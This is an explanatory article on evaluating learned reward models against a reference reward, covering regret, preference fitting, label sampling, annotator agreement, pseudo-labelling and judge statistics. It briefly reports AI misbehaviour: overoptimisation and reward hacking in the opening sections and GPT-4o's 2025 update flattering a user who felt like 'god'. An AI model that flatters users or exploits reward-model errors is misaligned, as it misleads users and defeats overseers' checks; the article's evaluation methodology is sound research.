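# Evaluating learned reward models against a trusted reference reward

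## Why a learned reward needs something to be compared with

A reward model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that scores an AI system's behaviour, giving better behaviour a higher score. Developers need such models for reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The rules of chess supply a reward, but nobody can write down a rule that scores how helpful an answer to a medical question is, so developers collect human judgements, fit a model to them, and train the system on the model's scores. If the scores are wrong, the training tends to go wrong too. Evaluating a reward model means finding out how far to trust its scores, preferably before training a system on them.

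### Reward, policy, return and regret

A thermostat example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic terms. The thermostat should keep a room at 70°F. At each step, it reads the temperature (the state) and switches the heater on or off (the action). The reward function gives 1 point for each step at which the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks the action, for instance "on below 70°F, off otherwise". With a chatbot, the policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole answer.

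The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Many set-ups give later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Now suppose that the thermostat trains on a faulty rule, one that pays a point for any temperature above 68°F. Under the faulty rule, a policy that never switches the heater off does as well as any other. Under the right rule it does badly. If the best policy would collect 90 points in an evening and the always-on policy collects 20, the regret is 70 points:

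regret = J(π\*) − J(π̂)

Here π\* is the best policy for the right reward, π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward, and J is a policy's expected return under the right reward. Computing regret therefore requires the right reward, or at least a substitute for it.

### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collect feedback on the system's outputs, fit a reward model to the feedback, and train the system to score well on the reward model.

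The feedback is usually a comparison. An annotator sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, which is a good deal easier than writing a good answer. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics for the chance that A wins a comparison with B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The terms r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. A has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if its score is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is done by minimising the average of −log P over those choices. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The scores therefore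 have no natural zero, and two reward models can give very different scores while predicting the same choices.

A reward model can fit annotators' choices well and still be a poor reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth like the answers in a mathematics dataset, because two reasonable annotators may disagree and an annotator may reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model that fits such labels will reward unfounded confidence too. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users to an absurd degree. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model called it "incredibly powerful". Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour by giving too much weight to being supportive.

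Developers can use a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy stays unchanged. It writes *n* answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Both methods also favour answers that score high by mistake. With enough optimisation, this leads to overoptimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

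### Training a policy and watching it

The obvious way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and look at what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes a strong case for it, holding that in principle only the performance of the trained language model matters, because producing that model is what the reward model is for. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) still describes the rollout method as the prevalent approach.

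This method is also slow, and Frick and colleagues call a full training run for each candidate reward model prohibitively expensive. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids it for the same reason, in environments where tasks are so long that finding the best policy is intractable. Even with unlimited computing power, the method can reject a good reward model or accept a bad one.

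The test can reject a learned reward that matches what users want, because the training algorithm may not find a policy that scores well on it. Gleave and colleagues call this a false negative. Wang and colleagues list the usual causes, including brittle algorithms, badly chosen settings and chance. An observer who sees only the poor policy cannot tell whether the reward or the training is at fault.

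A reward model can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a strong existing reward model as the reference and made a second reward from it that ranked all answers in the same order but with scores closer together. When they trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on this compressed reward, the reference score rose much more slowly than it did with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Reinforcement learning relies on differences in score among the answers the policy is likely to write, so when those differences are small, each training step changes little. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect learned reward even raised the reference score more than training on the reference itself, so a test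 stopped there would have ranked the learned reward higher. In best-of-*n* sampling, the compressed reward would have picked the same answers as the reference, because picking the top answer uses only the order. The result of such a test therefore applies to a reward combined with a particular training method, starting policy and budget.

The test can also pass a bad reward. This mistake is more worrying because a policy that looks fine gives nobody a reason to keep checking. Gleave and colleagues illustrate this false positive with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned the order A, C, B. The trained policy goes to A, so every rollout looks right. When the system moves to a setting where A is out of reach, the same reward leads it to C, the state the user likes least. Rollouts in the test environment couldn't have exposed the error because the policy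 never had to choose between B and C there.

A change in the physics of an environment can have the same effect as a missing option. The same paper describes two rewards on a three-by-three grid, Path and Cliff, that share a best route as long as every step goes where intended. When there is a serious risk of slipping, the best policies differ, because under Cliff it becomes worth taking a penalty of 1 to avoid a drop with a penalty of 4.

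Rewards learned by existing algorithms also show the problem. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations and trains a policy alongside it, in a maze whose true reward they knew. The policies trained alongside two such rewards earned true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained from scratch on the same two rewards, in the same maze, earned −27.3 and −30.7. Apparently the rewards were reasonable along the routes the first policies took but unreliable in the places a new policy visits early in training.

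McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same failure in rewards learned from preferences. In a simulated running task, when the first policy received more training between rounds of labelling, it ran better, but new policies later trained on the finished reward ran worse. They suspect that a skilled policy produces almost only good runs to compare, so the reward model learns little about the bad runs that every new policy starts with. Their tasks were simple and their labels synthetic, and they leave open whether the same cause operates in larger systems.

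Training a new policy from scratch on a learned reward is a stricter test of that reward than watching the first policy, but it isn't conclusive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal results for new policies trained on repaired rewards in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. But in the glucose task, performance got worse once training ran for much longer than it had during the repair.

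How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. McKinney and colleagues concede that someone who needs a passable policy only for the exact training environment can keep the policy and discard the reward. A false positive does that person no harm, but it becomes harmful once someone trains a different or more powerful system on the same reward, or uses the reward under conditions the test did not include.

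Somebody watching a policy still needs a standard for deciding whether its behaviour is good. In a simulation, researchers can calculate the policy's return under a true reward that they wrote themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this dependence on a known reward as a weakness of the method, along with the difficulty of separating errors in the learned reward from errors in training. Outside simulations, human readers or another model must judge the behaviour, and their judgements also need checking.

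### Three rewards and an ambiguous word

Evaluating a learned reward involves three distinct rewards. The true reward scores behaviour the way the people concerned actually want it scored, but an evaluator can seldom consult it. The reference reward is a trusted stand-in for the true reward that the evaluator uses as the standard. The learned reward is the model under test. For the thermostat, the true reward might be the comfort of the people in the room, the reference reward their careful ratings of twenty evenings, and the learned reward a model fitted to thousands of hasty button presses. The rule about 70°F is also only a stand-in for their comfort.

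*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that benchmarks often come with a true reward, whereas people turn to reward learning when they cannot specify one by hand. Comparing a learned reward with the true one is therefore easiest on benchmarks, where it is least needed, and elsewhere some stand-in for the true reward is hard to avoid.

In experiments, the reference is often a stronger model. Razin and colleagues used a public reward model called ArmoRM. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for its larger ones, on the grounds that the reference has to be more capable than the model under test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) allowed any reward model to be the reference. It built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training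 labels, then used each as the reference for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. These designs treat the reference as correct by definition, which is legitimate for studying how training behaves but leaves open whether the reference agrees with people.

The literature has no settled names for the learned reward and the reference, and the word "proxy" can mislead. Gleave and colleagues use it for the reference, a reward fitted to a large human dataset that stands in for the true reward when others test their algorithms. Lambert, Razin and colleagues, and most other work on language models use it for the learned reward, and call the reference "gold", "golden" or "ground truth". Frick and colleagues use it for test tasks that take less compute than the full training run they stand in for. Each usage is reasonable, since all of these are substitutes for something out of reach. But "the proxy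 was wrong" can mean that either the reference or the learned reward failed, depending on the paper.

An evaluator who has a reference reward can compare a learned reward with it in three ways. The first measures how far apart the two rewards' values are over a chosen set of cases, after removing differences that cannot affect the best policy, as the EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues does. The second counts how often both rewards give the higher value to the same output in a pair. The third trains a policy on the learned reward and measures how much return, according to the reference reward, was lost by doing so.

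## How a reference reward is built from a small labelled subset

Each of these comparisons needs a reference reward. To build one, an evaluator asks experts to label a small share of the cases carefully, then either uses those labels as they are or fits a reward that extends them to the remaining cases. Suppose an evaluator has 20,000 chatbot answers to medical questions, written by several chatbots, and can pay for 600 labels, each one expert's judgement of one answer. At least 97% of the answers will then have no label. The evaluator's choice of which answers to show the experts, and of the rules for labelling them, limits what the finished reference can show. Both choices are hard to undo later.

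### Choosing the cases

The simplest way to choose the subset is to draw answers at random, each with the same chance of selection. For *MedGUIDE*, a benchmark that tests whether language models follow cancer-care guidelines, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated 16,000 multiple-choice questions and had experts score a random 500. A random draw represents the whole set fairly, but it yields few examples of anything rare. If 1% of the chatbots' answers are dangerous, 600 random labels will include about six dangerous answers.

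An evaluator who needs more cases of a rare type can use stratified sampling, which divides the cases into groups (strata) and samples each one separately. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library with two rules for dividing the labels among strata. Proportional allocation assigns labels in proportion to each stratum's size. Neyman allocation assigns them in proportion to size multiplied by the standard deviation of an automatic score, so strata with more varied scores receive more labels. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 answers give medication doses, and the standard deviation of their automatic scores is twice that of the other 18,000. Out of 200 labels, the dose answers would get 20 under proportional allocation and about 36 under Neyman allocation. Both rules are meant for estimating the average over all answers, so an evaluator who wants to assess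 the dose answers separately has to label more of them than either rule provides.

Oversampling does no harm if the evaluator records each case's chance of selection. Say the experts label 100 dose answers and 100 others, and a candidate reference disagrees with them on 30 of the dose answers and 10 of the others. The raw error rate is 20%. But each labelled dose answer represents 20 answers in the whole set, and each of the others represents 180, so the estimate for the whole set is (30 × 20 + 10 × 180) / 20,000, or 12%. The evaluator needs the selection chances to make this correction. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) uses the same sampled cases and selection chances for the paired methods it compares. One of its designs also takes at least two labels from every stratum, the minimum needed to estimate variation within a stratum.

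*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a method that labels only the cases where an automatic judge is least confident. Cases where the judge is confident then have no chance of selection, so no weighting can reveal its confident mistakes. The same paper describes a safer variant that draws cases in proportion to their predicted error and mixes in 10% uniform sampling for stability. The uniform share also gives every case some chance of selection.

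*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that assigning fewer human reviews to strata where the judge is reliable saves the most labelling when reliability differs widely between strata. But an evaluator has to know those differences beforehand, and measuring them also requires labels.

The source of the outputs matters as much as the sampling rule. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for models that judge computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate websites and software through the screen. Agents from four model families attempted human-written tasks, with one to three agents per task. Because the agents differed in ability, the final set contained 43% successes and 57% failures. A single strong agent would probably have given the reference few failures, the same gap that McKinney and colleagues suspected in reward models trained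 on mostly good runs.

The choice of cases can also greatly change how accurate a judge appears on the benchmark. The best of 27 judges matched the human label on 89.7% of the full set, but on only 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. A judge that always answered "fail" would have done equally well on that subset.

### Writing the labelling rules

Experts who score the same answer need to judge it by the same criteria. Li and colleagues wrote five clinical criteria, each with a scale from 1 to 5 and a description of every level. For clinical plausibility, a realistic patient history gets a 5 and a medically impossible one gets a 1. Their example of an impossible history is a localised thyroid cancer treated first with systemic chemotherapy.

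Rules also have to settle borderline cases, and each decision becomes part of the reference. In the benchmark of Sun and colleagues, an agent fails if it gives the right answer without having found or checked it in the environment. An agent blocked by a login wall also fails, even if it behaved sensibly. Detours don't count against an agent that reaches the goal. These choices are defensible, but a learned reward that credits a correct guess will look wrong against this reference, even though a user who only wanted the answer might agree with its score.

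In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) derive their standards from interviews with senior experts. They show the experts real AI outputs, ask them to explain their judgements, and draft standards from the reasoning that recurs. They then revise the draft until outside experts can apply it consistently. Their standard for political neutrality became a flowchart that first sorts prompts by type, because arguing one side isn't a failure when the user asked for it. They finalise the standards before tuning an automated judge to the labels. An evaluator who changes the standards partway through labelling has to relabel the earlier cases or accept a reference that mixes two versions.

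### Collecting labels and settling disagreements

Sun and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,128 runs independently and write down their reasons. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers discussed each of the other 282 and decided the verdict together instead of voting. The team discarded 109 runs with quality problems and kept 1,019. The work took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes per run kept. At three labels per answer, the budget of 600 labels would cover only 200 medical answers.

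Even this process left mistakes. When the senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for the hard subset, they found that 18 labels, nearly 5%, were wrong. The rate over the whole set is probably lower, since these were difficult cases. Also, if the discarded cases tend to be the hard ones, the reference covers an easier set than the one a policy will encounter.

Pairs of annotators in this study agreed on 83.3% of the runs, but two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question already agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

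alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797. For a two-way verdict with 83.3% pairwise agreement, the plain formula gives at most 1 − 0.167/0.5, or about 0.67, so their figure is not directly comparable with alphas from other studies.

Goldfarb and colleagues treat 0.67 as the lowest acceptable alpha. On held-out cases, their two experts reached 0.83 on the type of a news source, 0.69 on whether a state controls the outlet, 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on the direction of political lean. A senior expert settles ordinary disagreements. Where experts differ in good faith, a larger group discusses the case and takes a majority vote only if it cannot agree. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a single final label hides real ambiguity, and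 that an equally qualified panel might have chosen different labels. Keeping the individual labels with the final one takes no extra work and lets an evaluator check later whether a learned reward departs from the reference mainly where the experts also disagreed.

Li and colleagues recorded only one score per criterion for each question, so their data can't show how far their experts agreed. Their annotator table shows that the six people they call experts were a third-year medical student and five people from biology, bioengineering and population-health programmes, all aged 24 to 28. They may well have scored the questions competently, but a reference fitted to their scores has less authority than one fitted to the scores of practising oncologists.

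Paid annotators may also hurry. A common safeguard is to hide check questions with known answers among the normal ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) requires the answers to these questions to be nearly certain, because a "wrong" reply to an evenly balanced question isn't evidence of carelessness. The questions must also look like the others, or annotators will save their effort for the checks. To find candidates, Liu and colleagues run a reward model over the comparisons and keep those where its predicted preference is furthest from 50%. Human experts can then filter the list. In an experiment with 90 annotators, these questions separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

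Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred check questions. Their theory predicts that annotators who know about the test will do just enough to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of check questions, so going from 25 to 100 questions cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. Since the questions are easy by design, an annotator can pass them all and still misjudge hard cases. The reward model used to select the questions should not be the one under evaluation, because its confident mistakes could end up in the answer key.

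### Keeping some labels out of the fit

If an evaluator fits a reference to 600 labels and checks it on the same 600, the result will look too good, because the fitted model has partly memorised them. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, divide the labels by use when they combine the verdicts of several language-model judges:

n_H = n_S + n_M + n_V

Of the n_H human labels, n_S are used to rank the available judges, n_M to fit the rule that turns the judges' verdicts into a score, and n_V to choose among the fitted candidates. The experiments also use a separate test set, but only after the final candidate is chosen. The error from choosing a candidate that only looked best grows with √(log C / n_V), where C is the number of candidates, so trying more candidates requires a larger n_V to keep this error the same.

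Goldfarb and colleagues followed the same principle. For source quality, they tuned an automated judge on about 230 labelled items and tested it on about 150 others. For neutrality, they tuned on about 100 items and tested on about 160 others.

Each label held out of the fit makes the fit a little worse. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (Ye, Zhao and Wang, 2025) studies this trade-off for estimating an average, such as the mean rating of a set of wines. Its method fine-tunes a language model on some of the human labels and uses the rest to measure and correct the model's remaining errors. Both uses have diminishing returns, so splitting the labels usually works better than using them all for one. The combined method needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human ratings to reach the same accuracy. With very few labels, however, prompting a model and correcting its output worked better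 than fine-tuning it.

Cross-fitting lets the evaluator use every label for both fitting and checking the reference. The evaluator divides the labels into, say, five parts, fits a reference on four, checks it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for checking. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) recommends cross-fitting when a model is trained on the same human labels that are later used to correct it. But cross-fitting produces five slightly different references, and the check measures their average quality, which may differ from that of one final model fitted to all the labels.

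### Using the labels directly or fitting a reward

The evaluator can use the labels directly as the reference, as Sun and colleagues do. Their benchmark scores a judge by the share of human verdicts it matches, without using a fitted model. But the labels can't score outputs that experts haven't labelled. If someone trains a new policy on the learned reward, experts have to label that policy's outputs before the evaluator can calculate how much reward it lost. A fitted reference can score those outputs immediately, but its errors limit how finely it can distinguish between two learned rewards.

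Regression suits labels that are scores. The evaluator adjusts a model r̂ to minimize the average of (r̂(x) − y)², where x is a case and y is the expert's score. Li and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model with five outputs, one for each clinical criterion. After training on the expert scores, the model rated the other 15,500 questions. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.28, or a typical error of about half a point on the five-point scale.

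Whether an error of half a point is good depends on how much the experts' scores vary. If half the questions deserve a 4 and half a 5, a model that always answers 4.5 is off by half a point every time, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The reported error is also probably a little low, because Li and colleagues chose the base model and training settings by searching over many combinations. They kept a question if all ten of its quality scores, five from the chosen model and five from a group of language-model judges, were above 2 and the average was above 3. This left 7,747 questions. For questions near a threshold, an error of half a point could decide whether they were kept.

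Preference fitting, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula, suits labels that are comparisons. It helps when experts can order outputs more reliably than they can score them. In an earlier robotics project that Konyushkova and colleagues describe, annotators drew a reward curve over a video. The heights of the curves were imprecise, so the project trained its model on the order of the values. Scores fitted to comparisons have no natural zero. A reference fitted only to comparisons between answers to the same question can therefore rank those answers, but it can't show whether any of them is acceptable, or whether a chatbot does better on one question than on another.

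Fitting can also mean writing instructions for a language-model judge and revising them until its verdicts match the experts'. On held-out cases, the judge that Goldfarb and colleagues built this way had F1 scores of 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. In a preliminary comparison, two AI coding agents wrote their own rules for source quality without seeing expert labels. On which sources were bad, the expert-guided judge's chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' rules. The agents had only one round of revision, so the comparison doesn't show how well their rules could have matched the experts' labels after more rounds.

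### Extending the labels with pseudo-labels

A small set of labels goes further if a model fitted to it labels the remaining cases itself and a new model then trains on both. Labels of this sort are called pseudo-labels. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm with camera images as input. They had about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four tasks, and used half of them for reward learning. The reward was to be 1 at moments when the task was complete and 0 otherwise, but their cheapest labels only marked whole episodes as successful. Their algorithm works as follows:

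1. In each successful episode, label every moment up to a fixed cut-off time 0 and every later moment 1. Label all moments of the unlabelled episodes 0, although some of those episodes succeeded too.
2. Split the episodes at random into halves A and B, and fit a reward model to each half.
3. Use the model from half A to relabel half B, and the model from half B to relabel half A.
4. Fit new models to the new labels, and repeat.

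The exchange in step 3 matters because a model that relabelled its own training data would largely repeat labels it had memorised, including the false zeros from step 1.

With 181 to 371 successful episodes per task, policies trained on the resulting reward came close to policies trained on the true reward in several cases. Simply imitating the successful episodes reached between a third and two thirds of the true-reward score. Konyushkova and colleagues also tried detailed labels, marking every moment in 16 to 47 episodes per task. Policies trained on a reward fitted to these episodes alone sometimes did no better than imitation. When they added the unlabelled episodes, marking every moment 0, the policies came close to the true-reward result, and using eight times as many detailed labels made little further difference. These counts exclude another 59 to 101 episodes per task that the team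 annotated to choose among reward models, which is more than the number with detailed labels in the fit.

Some reward models that classified moments poorly still trained useful policies, and Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that rewards need not be perfect. Their follow-up test suggests that this tolerance for errors comes largely from the training algorithm. Their main algorithm, critic-regularised regression, imitates recorded actions and uses the reward only to choose which ones to imitate more. When they switched to D4PG, which does not imitate recorded actions in this way, training on a learned reward failed completely, although D4PG had reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true reward. A training algorithm cannot compensate for errors in a reference reward, because the reference's scores directly affect the evaluation result.

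In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used pseudo-labels to train reward models for language. They fitted a model to labelled comparisons, used it to predict the better answer in each unlabelled pair, kept the predictions made with at least 80% confidence, and retrained on the enlarged set. After three rounds, an 8-billion-parameter model given a sixteenth of the labels improved from 68.8% to 84.2% average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The same model trained on all the labels reached 86.2%. But a sixteenth of the labels is 43,750 comparisons, more than 70 times the budget of 600.

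The confidence threshold removes doubtful predictions but lets confident mistakes back into the training data. One smaller model in the same study gained 12 points on average, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 53% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. He et al. name a weak starting model as the main limitation, because its errors can spread from round to round. *PerSPL* (2026), a more recent method for personalised preferences, should limit this spread because it calibrates confidence on human-labelled examples only, replaces all pseudo-labels after each round, and restarts the reward model from random values.

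Sun and colleagues took pseudo-labels from several strong judge models, keeping the roughly 85% of runs on which the judges largely agreed. This gave nearly 100,000 training samples without new human labels. The larger of two reward models trained on them matched 85.6% of the human verdicts in the benchmark. However, filtering by agreement does little to remove errors that the judges share. Across all 27 judges in the study, accepting a failed run was three times as common as rejecting a successful one, and the judges tended to make mistakes on the same runs. Sun and colleagues added a second training stage to reduce this error, but an evaluator who builds a reference from agreeing judges needs human labels to measure how much of it remains.

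### Dividing 600 labels

For the 20,000 medical answers, a reasonable plan spends the labels like this:

| Purpose | Answers | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out the rules | 20 | 40 |
| Fitting | 260 | 260 |
| Checking | 100 | 100 |
| Reserve | 130 | 200 |

Two experts first label the same 20 answers, compare their reasons and rewrite any rule they interpreted differently. The evaluator then draws the other 490 answers at random within two strata, about 30% of them from the 2,000 dose answers and 70% from the rest, and records each answer's chance of being selected. Answers to the same question should all go to the same part of the plan, so that the fitted model isn't trained on the questions used to check it.

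The 260 fitting labels go to 260 different answers, because labelling a new answer usually improves a fit more than labelling the same answer again. That is too few labels to train a large reward model from scratch, so the evaluator should start from an existing judge and adjust its scores. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026), calibration, which adjusts a model's output scores to match labels, closed a median 23% of the gap between a general model and purpose-built classifiers, and gained little beyond about 100 labels. Searching for better-worded questions to the model closed 72%, but needed 876 to 1,500 labels. In 16 of 20 comparisons by Zhu and colleagues, simple ways of combining seven judges' scores had a lower error than a table with an entry for every pattern of verdicts. Seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 patterns, so 260 labels would give about two labels per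 pattern.

The 100 checking labels are for choosing between candidate references, such as the calibrated judge and a small regression model. The list of candidates should stay short, because going from 5 to 50 raises the scale of the selection error by more than half, according to Zhu and colleagues' formula.

The evaluator opens the reserve only after making that choice. All 130 answers in it get one label, 60 of them get a second label from another expert, and a third expert uses the last 10 labels to settle disagreements. If pairs of experts disagree as often as Sun and colleagues' annotators did, the 60 double labels will produce about ten disagreements. The double labels also show how well experts agree with one another, which is the fair standard for judging the reference. Giving each of four experts 25 hidden check questions would use another 100 labels. For a small group that writes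 down its reasons, double labelling is probably a better use of labels.

Suppose the chosen reference disagrees with the experts on 30% of the dose answers in the reserve and 10% of the others. The weighted error is again 12%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. For the dose answers alone, the margin is about 14 points because there are only 40 labels, which is too wide to support a firm claim about doses. The evaluator can also use the reserve to correct averages that the reference produces, which is called prediction-powered inference. But if the evaluator dislikes the result and refits the reference, the 130 answers become checking data, and the evaluator needs fresh labels to test the new version fairly.

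## What a reference must satisfy before it can serve as a baseline

In the medical example, the reference disagrees with the experts on about 12% of answers, which may be accurate enough for some comparisons but not for others. Before relying on a reference, an evaluator should check that it agrees with fresh expert labels about as well as experts agree with one another, that it is independent of the models under test, and that it covers the outputs that trained policies will produce. The evaluator also needs enough labels to tell the candidates apart, and has to recheck the reference when newer models appear.

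### Agreement with fresh expert labels

With the double-labelled reserve in the medical plan, the evaluator can compare how often the reference matches an expert with how often two experts match each other.

The agreement between experts is easy to mistake for an upper limit. In the study by Sun and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on 83.3% of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose that every annotator is right with the same probability *a* and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

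a² + (1 − a)² = 0.833

This gives *a* ≈ 0.91. A perfect reference would therefore match a single annotator's label about 91% of the time, and a reference that matches it 83% of the time is about as accurate as one annotator. If the annotators share some mistakes, they are less accurate than this estimate, and we can't detect that from their agreement.

An evaluator needs a second label for each item to tell a bad reference from noisy labels. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. The judges' median agreement with the votes was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because each comparison had only one vote, Han and Kim could not separate the judges' errors from the voters' quirks.

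OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna clearly failed as a judge. Of 23 pairs of chatbots between which users had a clear preference, it reached a firm conclusion about 14 and was right about only seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were each right about 22 of the 23. Evaluators without human labels often check a judge against a second one, but this would not have shown which judge to trust. Luna and Haiku reached the same firm conclusion on eight pairs, and that agreement alone would not have revealed that one of them was a poor judge. Haiku and Flash-Lite made the same single mistake, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

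### Choosing an agreement statistic

Haiku and Flash-Lite judged whole chatbots well, although their agreement with single votes was only 0.27 and 0.30. Random errors on single battles largely cancel when averaged over a hundred battles. The same two judges would be much less useful for scoring individual answers, so how much agreement a reference needs depends on its use.

The measured agreement between the reference and the expert also depends on the statistic. Raw agreement is the share of cases to which both give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does, but it works only for two labellers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases that the reference calls bad and the share of good cases that it calls good.

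These statistics can rank judges differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges tested on 1,000 cases, 83 of which violate a safety policy. The table adds kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, and a useless judge that calls everything harmless.

| Judge | Violations caught | Harmless cases passed | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
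| A | 63 of 83 | 784 of 917 | 84.7% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 47 of 83 | 848 of 917 | 89.5% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Always "harmless" | 0 of 83 | 917 of 917 | 91.7% | 0 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless judge first because violations are rare. Kappa shows that this judge is useless but still ranks B above A. If half the cases were violations and each judge kept the same error rates, A's kappa would rise to 0.61 and B's to 0.49, so A would rank above B. Balanced accuracy would stay the same.

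Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for comparing how often different systems misbehave. If a system's true violation rate is *x*, the judge reports a rate of

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

where TPR is the share of violations it catches and FPR the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. For two systems, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. Judge A would report a real gap of 10 points as about 6 points, and judge B would report it as about 5. Balanced accuracy is (TPR − FPR + 1)/2, so it ranks judges by how much of the real gap they preserve.

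This argument assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every system. Collot and colleagues concede that the assumption fails when a judge is biased towards its own model family. Balanced accuracy also weights the two error rates equally, whereas somebody screening medical answers may care far more about missed dangers than about false alarms. Plain accuracy works well for pairs of answers shown in random order, since each position wins about half the time. It is safest to report the four counts behind the table, because readers can calculate any of these statistics from them. Kappa or alpha remains suitable for comparing two experts when neither is the standard for the other.

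High agreement does not rule out a harmful bias. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which the systems were equally good but the judge was biased. A standard significance test should report a false difference in 5% of such comparisons. For most agreement measures on rating scales, false differences were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called "almost perfect". With yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa did lower the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. A likely explanation is that a judge with little random error matches people on most cases, but the low noise also makes its small bias easier to detect, so the test reports a difference between the systems. The evaluator should therefore calculate agreement separately for each system's outputs and check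 whether the errors are mostly in one direction.

### A floor and a ceiling

An accuracy score means little without knowing what a useless method and a perfect one would have scored. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell if an answer matches a known solution. On its harder set, GPT-4o was right 72.6% of the time. Of the 1,000 answers in that set, 709 are wrong, so a program that always replies "wrong" would score 70.9%. On the main set, where half the answers are correct, GPT-4o scored 93.2% and the same program would score 50%. GPT-4o therefore closed 6% of the gap between that program's score and 100% on the harder set, and 86% on the main set.

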